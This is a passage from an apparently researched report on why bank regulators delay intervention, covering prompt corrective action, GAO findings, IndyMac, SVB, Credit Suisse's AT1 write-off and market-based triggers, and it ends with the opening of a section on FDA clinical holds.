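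A third rule may matter more for early intervention. Regulators can issue an enforcement order against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term that Congress never defined. Some courts had relied on a 1966 standard, under which abnormal risk or loss only had to be among the "possible consequences" of a practice. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out a definition that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August, effective 2 November. A practice must now have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be *likely* to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The rule also restricts formal warnings to banks, known as matters requiring attention. Unless a bank has broken a law, examiners may issue one only for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to do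 so or to put the insurance fund at material risk. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

Supporters said that examiners had been giving banks too many findings about paperwork and that a clear standard would focus them on real financial danger. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their supervisory experience (Federal Register, 2026). The opponents' claim does fit the GAO's 72 banks, where poor lending policies typically came first, followed by bad loans, then losses, and finally a shortage of capital.

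Moving from "possible" to "likely" raises the threshold, so it should produce fewer false alarms and more missed problems. Its effect on PCA is less certain. Regulators can treat a bank as if it were in a lower category if they find an unsafe practice, so the narrower definition may make that power harder to use. They can still rely on the other ground, an unsafe condition, which the new rule does not define.

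## Did prompt corrective action end regulatory delay?

Because of PCA, regulators no longer leave insolvent banks open for years, as the Bank Board did with hundreds of thrifts. Most of the delay since 1992 has come earlier, between when examiners notice that a bank is badly run and when its capital falls below a threshold. PCA sets no deadline for acting during that period, and regulators have often waited much as they did in the 1980s.

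### Fifteen quiet years

When regulators were writing the PCA rules in September 1992, the FDIC predicted that the rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion in assets. A year later, according to American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*, fewer than 1% of banks, with about 0.7% of the industry's assets, were in any of the three undercapitalised categories. Banks had returned to profit before the new law could affect many of them.

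The early reviews were therefore favourable but not very informative. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) examined how the OCC and the Federal Reserve had treated 61 undercapitalised banks, and found that the two regulators had generally taken the prescribed steps. As of September 1996, no regulator had used section 39, the part of the law meant to catch problems before capital fell.

The GAO reviewed PCA again in 2007. The number of undercapitalised banks and thrifts had dropped from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and none had failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The auditors examined 18 institutions to which regulators had applied PCA, of which 15 had stayed open, merged or closed at no cost to the insurer, and three had failed with losses. All 18 were on a watch list by the time their capital category fell. The auditors also collected the inspectors general's findings on 14 costly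 failures since 1992 in which regulators had used PCA. The inspectors general found that the regulator could have used it sooner in two of them.

In 2010 the head of the OCC gave PCA some of the credit for the years without failures. But a property boom would have produced much the same result, and the 1991 act had also required annual examinations, so even a real improvement could not be attributed to the capital thresholds alone. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports a better argument from FDIC officials, that banks often hold more capital than they need so as to stay well above the thresholds. If so, PCA prevents some failures without being triggered, and a study of failed banks cannot detect that benefit.

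### The first real test

More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2010. The GAO put the cost to the insurance fund at almost $60 billion. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, later estimated the cost at $82.4 billion for 325 failures.

Regulators kept to the law's firmest deadline. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 117 banks became critically undercapitalised, which gave regulators 90 days to close them. Regulators closed 105 within that time and the other 12 within 129 days, which the law permits if the FDIC agrees. One quarter before failure, the median failed bank still reported equity worth 1.76% of its assets, compared with minus 1.03% in 1980–1994. Regulators told the inspectors general that it helped to have a "bright line" that state officials and bankers could easily understand.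 State officials often face heavy pressure to keep a local bank open.

Yet closing banks earlier did not make failures cheaper for the insurer.

| Loss to the insurer as a share of failed institutions' assets | 1980–1994 | 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 11.4% | 25.1% |
| Thrifts (excluding Washington Mutual) | 25.4% | 24.9% |
| All | 20.6% | 25.0% |

Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, cost the fund nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought it. FDIC officials warned that the comparison was premature, since the final losses would take five to ten years to emerge. Losses were high mainly because failed banks' assets were worth much less than their books showed. In a group of 190 failed banks, the FDIC's valuers marked assets down by a median of 36%, many times the little capital the banks still reported.

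The delay that PCA was supposed to prevent had occurred before the 90 days began. The GAO traced 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010. Regulators had put 82.5% of them on a watch or review list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators' responses during that time varied widely. For 136 failed banks, the GAO determined when regulators first took an enforcement action, formal or informal, other than PCA.

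| When the bank failed | No enforcement action until the last 90 days | No enforcement action until the last 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to June 2009 | 28% | 50% |
| After June 2009 | 8% | 22% |

A bank in one of the GAO's case studies went onto a watch list at the end of 2007. In December 2008 examiners cut its overall rating from 2 to 4 on a scale where 5 is worst. The first enforcement action followed on 30 June 2009, eighteen months after the listing. Three months after that the bank was undercapitalised, and it later failed. The improvement in the table's second row may mean that regulators had learned from the first wave of failures. It may also be that banks failing later had shown signs of trouble for longer, which gave even a slow regulator time to act.

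The inspectors general's findings were only superficially more favourable. In their sample of 111 undercapitalised banks, 86% had received a formal enforcement action, usually before capital fell below the minimum. But that could still be long after the bank's problems began. In 120 failures that the inspectors general had reviewed in detail, examiners gave the bank one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before it failed, and it became undercapitalised a median of 107 days before. The weaknesses behind those ratings had begun earlier. Examiners often said that a bank's healthy earnings and capital had left them few options, as examiners had also said of the 1980s.

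Regulators could demand plans from banks under section 39. The OCC did so with 21 banks between 2006 and early 2010, but the other regulators rarely used it. Officials said that their ordinary enforcement powers were faster and more flexible. They also told the inspectors general that starting the section 39 procedure could commit them to a formal order, as Congress had intended. Agencies tend to avoid a tool that commits them to act when they are free to use one that doesn't.

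### No bank without the rule

None of this establishes how much worse the crisis would have been without PCA. The thresholds took effect for every insured American bank on the same day in December 1992, so there is no comparison group that went through 2008 without them. Comparing the two crises is a poor substitute, because the slump of 2008 was much more sudden than the long decline of the 1980s. Nearly half of the failed banks that went through PCA failed after being undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

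The GAO provides the nearest thing to a comparison group. Of 295 banks that failed between 2006 and September 2010, 270 had first fallen below a capital threshold and 25 had not. The median loss was 27.7% of assets in the first group and 29.1% in the second. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, the GAO found losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the second group, the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. Those 25 banks were also subject to the same law but failed without triggering it, in some cases because they ran out of cash first.

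There is better, though indirect, evidence that PCA changed what regulators did. The deposit insurance fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The Bank Board had left insolvent thrifts open mainly because its fund was empty, but regulators closed 157 banks in 2010. The FDIC was in a stronger position than the old thrift fund because it could collect premiums in advance and borrow from the Treasury. Still, the 90-day rule made it hard for regulators to spread the closures over a decade.

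### Eighteen million dollars

A deadline triggered by a bank's capital ratio does little good if the regulator helps to falsify the ratio. IndyMac was a Californian thrift with about $32 billion in assets, many of them mortgages to borrowers who had given little proof of their income. In May 2008 its auditors required adjustments that would have left its total capital ratio for the end of March just under the 10% minimum for a well-capitalised bank. On 9 May its parent company paid in $18 million. Darrel Dochow, a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had replaced the Bank Board, allowed IndyMac to record the money as though it had arrived by 31 March.

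The immediate benefit of the backdating was that IndyMac kept its access to funding. IndyMac relied on brokered deposits, large sums that intermediaries move to whichever bank pays best, and a bank that is no longer well capitalised needs a waiver from the FDIC to take them. The waiver would also have brought the FDIC into the case as a second agency. IndyMac failed on 11 July after a run by depositors, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $10.7 billion. The Treasury's inspector general made the backdating public that December, and later found that several other thrifts had backdated capital too. Dochow had been a senior supervisor at the Bank Board in the late 1980s, when it took the Lincoln Savings case away from its San Francisco office.

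The backdating probably added little to the cost of IndyMac's failure. By May 2008 the bad mortgages were already on its books, and losing brokered deposits two months earlier might only have brought the collapse forward. The episode is more troubling as a test of the rule, because IndyMac was not close to the threshold for mandatory closure and an official still distorted the figures to spare it a milder consequence. The OTS got its income from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised, and IndyMac was one of the largest. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

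### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023. PCA played no part in either case because both banks' capital ratios were above the thresholds at which section 38 requires action. First Republic, which failed seven weeks later, had been well capitalised at every examination, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision*.

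SVB and Signature showed other signs of risk. Between 2019 and 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% among 19 similar banks. Both relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners have the most reason to withdraw their money if a bank looks weak. The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, and the FDIC, which supervised Signature, had noted problems as early as 2018. Over the next five years, they issued no enforcement actions against either bank, the GAO found in March 2024.

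The Federal Reserve downgraded SVB in June 2022 and began work the next month on an informal action, a kind of agreement that carries no penalties if the bank breaks it. Examiners had still not finished it when the bank failed eight months later, the GAO reports. The FDIC took some steps to address Signature's management and its access to cash, but did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

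The GAO thinks vague procedures may have contributed to the delay. The Federal Reserve's rules on when to move from criticism to enforcement often contained no measurable criteria. The Federal Reserve also had a weaker legal basis for enforcing governance standards than the OCC, which had made its standards for large banks enforceable under section 39 in 2014. It had only guidance, and in 2021 it had adopted a rule that it would not bring enforcement actions for breaches of guidance. Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that they could still act against any unsafe practice. That is true, but they didn't act against SVB until it was close to collapse.

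It is doubtful that a faster agreement would have saved SVB. By the autumn of 2022, rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and a bank that announces it needs capital can set off the run it is trying to avoid. To make a difference, supervisors would probably have had to restrain SVB in 2020 or 2021, when it was profitable and growing fast and its managers could point to excellent capital ratios.

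The first estimate of the cost was $22.5 billion, and by November 2024 the GAO was citing a net loss to the insurance fund of $3.2 billion. The net loss understates the cost of the failures because it excludes what other banks must repay the fund through a special charge. The law imposes this charge when the government chooses to protect uninsured depositors, as it did here.

### Escalation after 2023

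The GAO made seven recommendations in its March and November 2024 reports. Progress since then has been slow, according to its pages for the two reports.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Require early action on signals other than capital | No action by February 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Adopt clear, measurable criteria for escalation | Still evaluating its procedures in August 2026 |
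| Federal Reserve | Decide whether to make governance standards enforceable | Assessing options in May 2025 |
| Federal Reserve | Finish the early-remediation rule due in January 2012 | Open; it says other rules cover most of the ground |
| FDIC | Track all supervisory recommendations centrally | Done by August 2025 |
| FDIC | Have managers consult examiners before changing their findings | Open; the FDIC promised procedures by June 2025 |
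| FDIC | Consider rotating the officials in charge of large banks | Open; the FDIC disagreed |

The fourth row is itself a case of missed deadlines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered the Federal Reserve to write a rule for dealing early with financial distress at large institutions, and the rule is now almost fifteen years late. The law did not specify what would happen if the Federal Reserve failed to write it.

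In August 2023, soon after the failures, the FDIC began requiring its examiners to *consider* escalating any serious concern that a bank had not corrected by the end of an examination cycle. The GAO calculated that this instruction would have required examiners to consider escalation at Signature as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials said they intended to replace "consider" with "require".

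The most important change since then is the August 2026 rule described earlier, in which the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe practice and so raised the threshold for escalation. According to the OCC (2026), examiners should now put financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the rule also limits how far back supervisors may look. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

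Both sides of this dispute can cite SVB. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, by the Federal Reserve's count, which fits the complaint that examiners raise too many points. But many of the early findings concerned governance and risk management at a profitable bank, and those would be harder to escalate under the new standard. The rule specifies how much officials must show before they act, but sets no deadline for acting once they can show it.

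### Why regulators wait

Case histories cannot separate the regulator's motives from the peculiarities of the bank. Three economic studies get closer.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how state and federal supervisors treat the same banks. The two take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so neither chooses when to examine a bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examination, which suggests that the tougher supervisor made them admit losses sooner. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts.

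The study found no support for the common explanation that lenient officials are hoping for jobs in the industry. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. State and federal supervisors worked under the same PCA thresholds but differed in the ratings they gave. Supervisors normally use these ratings to decide when to begin enforcement. An overall rating of 3 usually leads to informal action, and a 4 or 5 to formal action. A lenient examiner can therefore delay enforcement without breaking a rule.

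Elections can also delay intervention. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Brown and Dinç followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Election dates do not normally depend on a bank's health, so this pattern is hard to explain except by politics, and it remained when Brown and Dinç accounted for economic conditions and elections called early. The size of the effect may differ in the United States, where bank regulators are more independent, but the Keating affair shows that political pressure exists there too.

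*When Time Is Not on Our Side* (Cole and White, 2017) examines 433 American commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014, while PCA was in force. It estimates that the insurer would have saved about $18.5 billion, or 37% of the $49.8 billion that the failures cost, if regulators had closed each bank when its bad loans had in effect used up its capital, regardless of what its books showed. The estimate depends on the paper's measure of true insolvency and covers only banks that failed. A regulator applying that measure at the time would also have closed some banks that recovered.

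### When waiting is right

That last point begins a serious defence of forbearance. Warnings seem obvious after a bank fails, but most banks that receive them do not fail. In the period that the inspectors general studied, examiners rated 1,122 banks as problem banks. Of these, 679 never became undercapitalised, and only 25 of the 679 had failed by the end of 2010. Even if every failure among undercapitalised banks is added, fewer than three in ten problem banks had failed by then. A law that required closure after a bad rating would have shut hundreds of banks that survived. But almost all the problem banks in the inspectors' sample were under formal enforcement orders, which may be why many survived, so the figures do not show that regulators should have left them alone.

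Closing a bank also does damage that never appears in the insurer's accounts, because borrowers lose a lender that knows them. *Are Banks Really Special?* (Ashcraft, 2005) examined healthy Texan banks that the FDIC closed because other banks in the same group had failed. This removes the usual worry that a weak local economy caused the failure. Income in the affected counties fell by roughly 3%. In a slump, closing many banks at once also means valuing their assets when few people want to buy them.

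Regulators appear to take such costs into account. *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks* (2015), by Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw, models regulators as repeatedly choosing whether to close a troubled bank now or wait, and estimates the costs that would explain the choices they made. The pattern of closures makes sense only if regulators see costs in closing a bank beyond the insurer's payout. The method cannot fully separate costs to the public, such as lost lending, which would justify some delay, from costs to the officials, such as pressure from a senator, which would not.

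A small calculation shows what the argument turns on. Suppose that closing a bank now costs L. If the regulator waits, the bank recovers with probability q and costs nothing. Otherwise it fails later and costs L + d, where d is the price of the delay. Waiting is cheaper on average if

(1 − q) × (L + d) < L, which means q > d / (L + d).

The right-hand side of the formula is the share of the final bill that is due to delay. Cole and White put that share at 37%, so by their estimate waiting saves money only if more than 37% of the banks left open recover. Of the 489 banks that became undercapitalised between 2006 and early 2010, 60% had failed by the end of 2010, 17% were off the problem list, and 24% were still on it. The recovery rate was therefore between 17% and 40%, depending on how many of that last group recovered. This comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different banks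 and the formula leaves out the wider damage from closures. Counting that damage would favour waiting. Even so, the comparison puts the burden of proof on the regulator who wants to wait.

Delay can also be justified in more elaborate models, such as the 2005 one described earlier. Morrison and White (2013) argue in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* that quiet forbearance can prevent a panic. When a regulator closes a bank, depositors elsewhere may conclude that the regulator is incompetent and withdraw their money from other banks it supervises. In practice, however, an incompetent regulator has the same reason to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a competent one.

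The regulator also partly controls how much harm delay does. An insolvent bank that is barred from growing, paying dividends or bidding for deposits has fewer ways to make matters worse than the thrifts had, so d is smaller and waiting is easier to justify. PCA automatically limits growth and dividends, but only once capital falls below the threshold. For the median failed bank in the inspectors' reviews, that happened 107 days before it failed.

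## Why do capital ratios warn late, and do other signals work better?

A bank's capital ratio depends on the value of its assets, which comes largely from the bank's own accounts. Losses can appear in those accounts late for several reasons. Borrowers in trouble often keep paying for a while, so a loan may go bad long before the books show it. The bank sets aside reserves for such losses, but its managers estimate how much it needs. Accounting rules also let a bank carry many assets at historical cost, so a bond it intends to hold until maturity stays on the books at roughly what the bank paid, whatever its market price. Managers also have some choice over when gains and losses appear. They can sell the bonds that have gained value and keep the ones that have lost it, or lend a struggling developer the money to pay the interest on an old loan.

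The GAO surveyed specialists on PCA for its 2011 review. Of the 28 who answered the questions about capital, 22 called it a lagging indicator and 23 said its measurement was subjective.

### A healthy ratio without any capital

A hypothetical bank has $700 million in loans and $300 million in ten-year government bonds that pay 2% a year. It owes depositors $930 million, so its capital is $70 million. Interest rates then rise to 5%. Nobody will pay full price for a 2% bond when new ones pay 5%, so the bonds' market value falls by 23%, or $69.5 million. Later, depositors withdraw $200 million. To pay them, the bank must sell bonds that it carries on its books at $260 million and now book a $60 million loss.

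| | Reported capital ($m) | Reported ratio | Capital with bonds at market value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rates rise | 70 | 7.0% | 70 |
| After rates rise | 70 | 7.0% | 0.5 |
| After the withdrawals | 9.7 | 1.3% | 0.5 |

The rise in interest rates wiped out the bank's capital at market value, but the reported ratio didn't move. The withdrawals caused no further loss at market value, yet they moved the bank from "well capitalised" straight to the critical category. Real banks also skip categories. Of the 270 failed banks that the GAO traced through PCA, 40% were already below the "undercapitalised" range when they first entered one of the three lowest categories.

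The case for historical cost is reasonable but depends on depositors staying, and at Silicon Valley Bank they left. If depositors stay and accept low interest, the bank can hold its bonds until the government repays them in full, and it never books the loss. Cheap deposits are also worth more to a bank when rates are high, so revaluing only the bonds exaggerates the damage. In the GAO's survey, 14 of 29 specialists thought that accounting changes such as greater use of market values would make PCA more effective, and seven thought they would make it less effective.

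### The GAO's tests of other indicators

The GAO also tested whether other figures would have given earlier warning. It compared each bank that failed between 2006 and September 2010 with two similar banks in the same state, and estimated how well six measures predicted failure over the following year. Five came from research on the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, and the GAO devised the sixth, an index of how far a bank concentrates its lending in a few sectors.

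A bank that was average on every measure had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. The table shows the chance for a bank one standard deviation above average on a single measure and average on the rest.

| Measure | Chance of failure within a year |
|---|---|
| Bad loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | 7.8% |
| Concentration of lending | 3.7% |
| Large certificates of deposit, as a share of liabilities | 3.1% |
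| Securities that the bank could sell, as a share of liabilities | 2.3% |
| Earnings, as a share of assets | 2.1% |
| Capital, as a share of assets | 0.1% |

Capital was therefore a strong predictor one year ahead but a weaker one two years ahead. When the forecast was extended from one year to two, capital's weight in the GAO's formula fell by more than three-quarters, while the weight of bad loans rose by half. This fits the GAO's earlier sample of 72 banks, where bad loans typically came before the shortage of capital.

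The other measures were most useful for the 25 banks that failed without ever falling below a PCA threshold. These banks were larger than the other failed banks and cost the insurance fund $443 million each on average, compared with $246 million. Using data from early 2008, the GAO's model put their average risk of failing over the next year at about 20%, similar to its figure for all the banks that later failed and far above the 3% for healthy banks.

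Examiners' ratings predicted failure, but less well than the financial figures did. On a standard measure of fit, the ratings alone scored 0.26, the financial figures alone scored 0.47, and the two together scored 0.48. A trigger could therefore use financial figures, which outsiders can check, and lose little predictive power by leaving out the ratings.

The GAO tested its model on the same failures it had used to fit it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. This is less of a problem for the five older measures, because researchers had chosen them during an earlier crisis. False alarms are a more serious limitation. Even if the model's estimates were exactly right, four out of five banks with a 20% risk of failure would survive the year. A risk of that size could justify stopping a bank from growing, but would hardly justify closing it. The GAO discussed the trade-off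 between false and missed alarms but did not propose a threshold.

### Triggers other than capital

The GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would require early and forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices. In its survey, 26 of 28 respondents thought a trigger based on asset quality, such as the share of bad loans, would improve PCA. Smaller majorities favoured triggers based on concentrated lending (20 of 29) and on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to raise cash (19 of 29).

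The FDIC preferred to strengthen the capital triggers. Sandra Thompson, the FDIC's head of supervision, wrote that other indicators "appear to have greater risk of unintended consequences", according to American Banker. She argued that capital requirements suit banks of every size and directly affect a bank's ability to absorb losses. The GAO replied that the basis for her concern about other indicators was unclear, since its own analysis had found them better at identifying the 25 banks that PCA missed.

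Thompson's argument is stronger than the GAO acknowledged. A shortage of capital directly exposes the insurer to loss, whereas concentrated lending is only associated with failure. A bank in a farming region that lends mainly to farmers may know its business better than a diversified rival does. Any rule that allowed for such cases would give officials back the discretion that PCA was meant to remove. Regulators had already tried in the 1990s to build concentration into the capital rules, but gave up because they could not develop a reliable measure.

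An indicator may also stop working once it has consequences. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. The share of bad loans predicted failure in 2008, when no automatic penalty depended on it. If a high share led to restrictions, a bank could give late borrowers new loans to repay the old ones, which would lower the share without improving the borrowers' finances. Capital ratios have the same problem, as IndyMac's backdated $18 million showed.

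### Prices that anticipate the regulator

The prices of a bank's shares and bonds seem to have advantages over capital ratios as warning signals. They change constantly, reflect the views of many investors with money at stake, and are harder for managers to adjust than a loan reserve. But they also reflect investors' predictions of what the regulator will do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyzes the consequences.

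In a simplified version of their model, traders know what a bank's shares would be worth without intervention, but the supervisor does not. Intervention, such as replacing bad managers, would add $10 to the value of a share. It also takes effort, so the supervisor wants to intervene only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $50. Now suppose the shares trade at $55. The supervisor cannot tell from the price alone whether the bank is worth $55 a share and needs no help, or is worth $45 and traders have added the $10 they expect from intervention.

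The outcome depends on how much the supervisor already knows. If examiners can estimate the bank's value with a margin of error below $5 either way, they can tell a $45 bank from a $55 one, so the supervisor can combine their estimate with the price and act correctly. When the margin is close to $5, the supervisor may still act correctly but may also misread the price. In the full model, a supervisor who relies on share prices may then intervene too often, and one who relies on the price of ordinary debt may intervene too rarely. With a margin above $5, the supervisor can no longer always act as intended. If the margin is large enough, no price is consistent with what traders expect, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading. Supervisors therefore still need good examiners, whose estimates are more useful when combined with market prices.

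A rule fixed in advance does not solve the problem. Suppose the law requires intervention whenever a bank's share price is below $50, and intervention would raise the value of a $45 share by $10. If traders expect intervention, they will pay $55, which is too high to trigger it. If they don't expect it, they will pay $45, which does trigger it. The same contradiction arises for any bank worth between $40 and $50 a share without intervention, so no price is consistent with the rule. A more sophisticated rule can restore a consistent price, but Bond and colleagues prove that no rule based on the price of a single security fully achieves what the supervisor wants. Any such rule fails for a range of share values at least as wide as the gain from intervention, here $10. Commitment solves the flood-plain problem because the difficulty there is keeping a promise, whereas a bank supervisor lacks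 information, and promising to act on the price makes the price less informative.

If the examiners' own estimate is fairly good, the supervisor can rule out the misreadings by watching both share and debt prices or by publishing that estimate, although banks may be less open with examiners who publish what they learn. A market in bets on whether the supervisor will intervene would work even if the examiners knew nothing. At a share price of $55, a high price for the bet would point to a bank worth $45 without intervention, and a low price to one worth $55.

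This ambiguity arises only when intervention benefits the investors whose security the supervisor is watching. If intervention harms them, as when a regulator sells off the bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, weak banks trade at even lower prices and the supervisor can interpret the price correctly. However, a separate draft paper, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009), argues that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know if the government will act on the price, which would make the price less informative.

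### Bonds that absorb losses

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, puts a trigger into a private contract. The bank pays interest on it as it would on an ordinary bond, but if a specified indicator falls to a set level, the bond either turns into shares or loses its value. The bank then owes less and has more capital, and no official has to decide that this should happen.

Some economists wanted to use the share price as the indicator, to avoid the accounting lag. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) argued that a CoCo with a share-price trigger generally does not produce a single, well-defined share price. Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and $20 million of CoCos, which convert if the share price is $5 or less. The "value" in the table is what remains for shareholders and CoCo holders together after subtracting the bank's other debts.

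| New shares for CoCo holders | Value ($m) | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80 | $6.00 | $4.00 | Both |
| 2 million | 65 | $4.50 | $5.42 | Neither |
| 4 million | 80 | $6.00 | $5.71 | $6.00 |
| 4 million | 65 | $4.50 | $4.64 | $4.64 |

If conversion creates 10 million new shares, CoCo holders receive $40 million in shares for a $20 million claim, at the existing shareholders' expense. The shares are worth $6 if investors expect no conversion and $4 if they expect it. Either expectation proves correct because the trigger price lies between the two, so a speculator might profit by driving the price down. If conversion creates only 2 million new shares, it favours the existing shareholders. A share price of $4.50 would then trigger conversion, but conversion would lift the price back above the trigger.

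Only the contract with 4 million new shares always produces a single share price, because at the $5 trigger price those shares are worth exactly the $20 million the bank owes. But this contract doesn't penalise shareholders, so it gives them no extra reason to stop managers from taking excessive risks. In Sundaresan and Wang's analysis, a contract therefore couldn't both guarantee a single share price and penalise shareholders.

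*On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2019) identifies an error that invalidates the earlier paper's first theorem, and shows that a single share price can exist even when conversion penalises shareholders. The table's first row suggests why this is possible when trading continues over time. At a share price of $6, investors can foresee that if the bank's value slipped to $70 million, the price would reach $5, the bonds would convert and the shares would drop at once to $3.50. They therefore won't pay $6 today, which undermines the higher of the two prices. The correction makes punitive CoCos with a market trigger more plausible, but the CoCos that banks have sold mostly rely on accounting ratios, which are subject to delays.

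### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse had issued CoCos with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Regulators call such bonds additional tier 1, or AT1. The bank had to write them off, rather than convert them into shares, if its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets fell to 7%, or to a lower level for some of the bonds. At the end of 2022 the ratio was about 14%, but customers were withdrawing their money, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over the bank with state support.

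The same day, the government amended an emergency ordinance to let FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, order a write-off. FINMA did so at once, and the bondholders lost everything. Shareholders, who normally bear losses before bondholders do, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

FINMA relied partly on a second trigger in the contracts, a "viability event", and did not claim that the capital ratio had reached its trigger. About 3,000 investors appealed, and in October 2025 a court revoked the order. According to the Federal Administrative Court's press release on the judgment, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and the state's help had only provided liquidity. The court also held that the order lacked an adequate basis in statute and that the new clause in the ordinance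 was unconstitutional. It has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off itself.

FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, which has since sided with the government in related cases. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a decision upholding the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In October 2026 the court also ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cut the bonuses of the bank's former senior managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). That ruling overturned a lower court's decision, but the bondholders' case was still pending a week later (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

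The numerical trigger was clear, but it measured capital, and the bank was running out of cash while its accounts still showed adequate capital. The viability event was defined broadly enough for officials to invoke it during a bank run, but more than three years later the courts are still deciding whether it had occurred.

### Simple or complex?

*The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, written with Vasileios Madouros, makes the best-known case for simple indicators. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. Haldane argued that bank regulators should likewise prefer simple rules, because complex ones fit past crises too closely and may fail in the next. Among about 100 large global banks, the simple leverage ratio at the end of 2006 was better at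 predicting which would get into trouble than ratios based on complex risk weights.

A simple indicator is easy to check and hard to dispute, but companies can exploit the many things it leaves out. Since the leverage ratio ignores risk, a bank can swap government bonds for speculative loans without changing it. Computing power has a similar weakness as a measure of an AI model's danger. Risk weights address this problem for banks, but somebody has to choose the weights. Regulators have often let large banks estimate them with their own models, which gives the banks another way to improve their risk-weighted capital ratios without becoming safer.

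The GAO's results suggest that a short formula with public inputs can remain useful in a new crisis, since five ordinary ratios that researchers had picked out in the 1990s still predicted bank failures in 2008. But no bank in that period faced automatic restrictions for scoring badly on the formula, so its success is only weak evidence that it would keep working once banks had a reason to manipulate their scores, the problem known as Goodhart's law.

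## How do FDA clinical holds work, and when have they come too late?

The FDA may stop a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold when its reviewers judge that the trial is too dangerous, or that the company has supplied too little evidence for them to tell. Reviewers use their judgment rather than a formula like those in banking law, so they can respond to warnings that no single number would capture. But they are also free to wait, and most of what they know comes from the company running the trial.

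### Thirty days to object

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains the results of animal studies, details of how the drug is made, and a plan for the trial, known as the protocol. The applicant, usually a company or a university researcher, is called the trial's sponsor.

Under section 312.40 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR), a trial of an investigational drug may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, even if the agency has not responded. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner or block it by imposing a hold.

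Section 312.42 lists the grounds for a hold. The FDA may halt a phase 1 trial, the first small test of a drug's safety, if volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It may also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. If the drug is for a life-threatening disease, the FDA may also impose a hold because the trial excludes men or women on the grounds that the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

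The same grounds apply in phases 2 and 3, when larger trials test whether the drug works. In these phases, the FDA may also stop a trial that is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives, since its volunteers would be taking risks for nothing.

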